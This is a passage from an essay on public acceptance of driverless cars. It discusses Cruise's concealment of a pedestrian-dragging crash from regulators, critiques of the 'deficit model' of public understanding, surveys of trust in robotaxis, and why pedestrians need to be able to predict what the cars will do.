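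The second ground in the DMV's suspension order concerns a meeting the day after the crash, when Cruise showed officials video. According to the order, the footage ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell officials that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the complete video and received it on 13 October.

Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the DMV the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had meant to show it all but that a poor internet connection had interfered. The firm also found that staff had relied on the video instead of describing the dragging. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

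The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver and later opened a case against the company for misleading the commission by omission. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle. In November 2024, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

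The woman's understanding of driverless cars made no difference to any of this. A display might have told her that the car was braking, but another driver had already thrown her in front of it. The suspension order doesn't show how much each ground counted, so it is unclear whether a more candid company would have kept its permits. The concealment was still damaging enough to bring in two state regulators and lead to a criminal case.

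The crash's effect on public opinion is harder to establish. GrowSF polled San Francisco voters the month before the crash and again nearly two years later. Support was much higher in the second poll, so any drop had reversed by then. Waymo kept its permits and kept operating, and voters may have blamed Cruise rather than the technology, as many people in Pittsburgh blamed Uber after Elaine Herzberg's death.

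### Opponents who are not ignorant

The idea that people will accept driverless cars once they understand them resembles an old assumption about science, which sociologists call the deficit model. openDemocracy describes it as the belief that people would "fall in line behind" science if scientists told them more about it. The site finds this belief implicit in the British campaign for public understanding of science that followed a Royal Society report in 1985. By 2000, a House of Lords committee was reporting a new mood for dialogue.

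Stilgoe and Cohen (2021) argue in *Rejecting acceptance* that public engagement on self-driving vehicles mostly follows a model in which people become aware of the technology, then accept it, then adopt it. Deloitte's *UK drivers among most sceptical globally about AI in cars* is a mild example, since Deloitte responded to the scepticism by calling for more "consumer education and engagement".

Stilgoe and Cohen object that this model treats members of the public as users, who decide whether to get into a robotaxi, instead of as citizens, who have views about whether the city should allow robotaxis, on which streets and under what rules. Citizens might reasonably oppose the cars while knowing exactly how they brake. Stilgoe and Cohen also object that the model presumes the technology is already well defined. Nobody has settled, for example, whether driverless cars will mostly carry passengers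 to railway stations or draw them away from buses, so the public has no finished technology to understand and then accept.

Stilgoe and Cohen draw on two large public dialogues in which they took part. One was probably the exercise that the British government commissioned on connected and autonomous vehicles (CAVs), which Stilgoe calls the first large-scale, in-depth dialogue of its kind in the world. Participants filled in a survey and then attended three workshops, which the UK government's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* lists as an introductory evening, a full day that included experience of a vehicle, and a half day on barriers and solutions. The organisers taught people about the technology, but on the full day they also asked them to define the "boundaries of acceptability", a question about conditions rather than knowledge. Stilgoe and Cohen conclude that such exercises can shift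 established ideas about both the technology and the public, if policymakers are open to that.

Two of the 2026 surveys support the objection. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four respondents wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had never ridden in a driverless car were no more likely to want this than people who had. If unfamiliarity were the reason, riders should have been less likely to want it.

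JD Power tested people's knowledge rather than asking them to rate it. The share who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, while its index of confidence in self-driving vehicles stayed at 39 out of 100. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works with JD Power on the index, concluded that the cars need "more than engineering progress, larger pilots or public education", and called for transparent performance data, rules and clear accountability.

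The flat index is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because people can know what full automation means without knowing what a car will do at a crossing. Any effect of learning the definition would also be hard to detect. If it raised a person's confidence by ten points, the extra 15% of people who learned it would raise the average by only 1.5 points (0.15 × 10). Sampling error and rounding could hide most of that, and bad news about the cars could have offset the rest.

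The deficit model also fits some of the crossing research better than the rest. Liu and Hirayama fit it well because they suggest using television commercials to teach the public. It applies less well to cars that brake early, since pedestrians don't have to learn anything and the company is responsible for making the car understandable.

### Why misprediction still matters

Opponents of driverless cars can be well informed, and pedestrians can still be afraid because they can't tell what a car will do. In a 2016 London School of Economics study, 55% of British motorists said they would be uncomfortable driving alongside an autonomous car and 28% said they would be comfortable. Rendall (2016) reports that they did not feel they could trust their interaction with a robotised vehicle. Hardly any of them can have encountered one, so their discomfort was about a car they had only imagined.

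People who had encountered driverless cars gave more concrete complaints. In July 2023, J.D. Power (2023) surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one. Those who thought the cars drove worse than humans cited collisions and abrupt, unnecessary stops, while those who thought they drove better cited their obedience to traffic laws. Both groups were judging the cars by behaviour that pedestrians can see. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) describes overtaking a test car in London that was stuck in the middle of a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was an obstacle. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic, and one incident is weak evidence, but a pedestrian in front of the stuck car would not have known when it was going to move.

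A pedestrian who is frightened each time she crosses, or who steps out on a signal meant for someone else, is worse off whether or not she supports driverless cars. The citizens Stilgoe and Cohen discuss could also use their say to demand cars that are easier to predict. In the Texas poll, 80% to 83% of respondents wanted companies to report all collisions to government agencies. Those reports would give regulators the information to check whether the cars stop when they should.

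How a company should test a display depends on the display's purpose. A light meant to win approval succeeds if it makes people feel safe, but for one meant to protect pedestrians, the company has to count how many of them step out when the light is wrong, as the Leeds researchers did. It then has to fit the light only if fewer people get hurt with it than without it.
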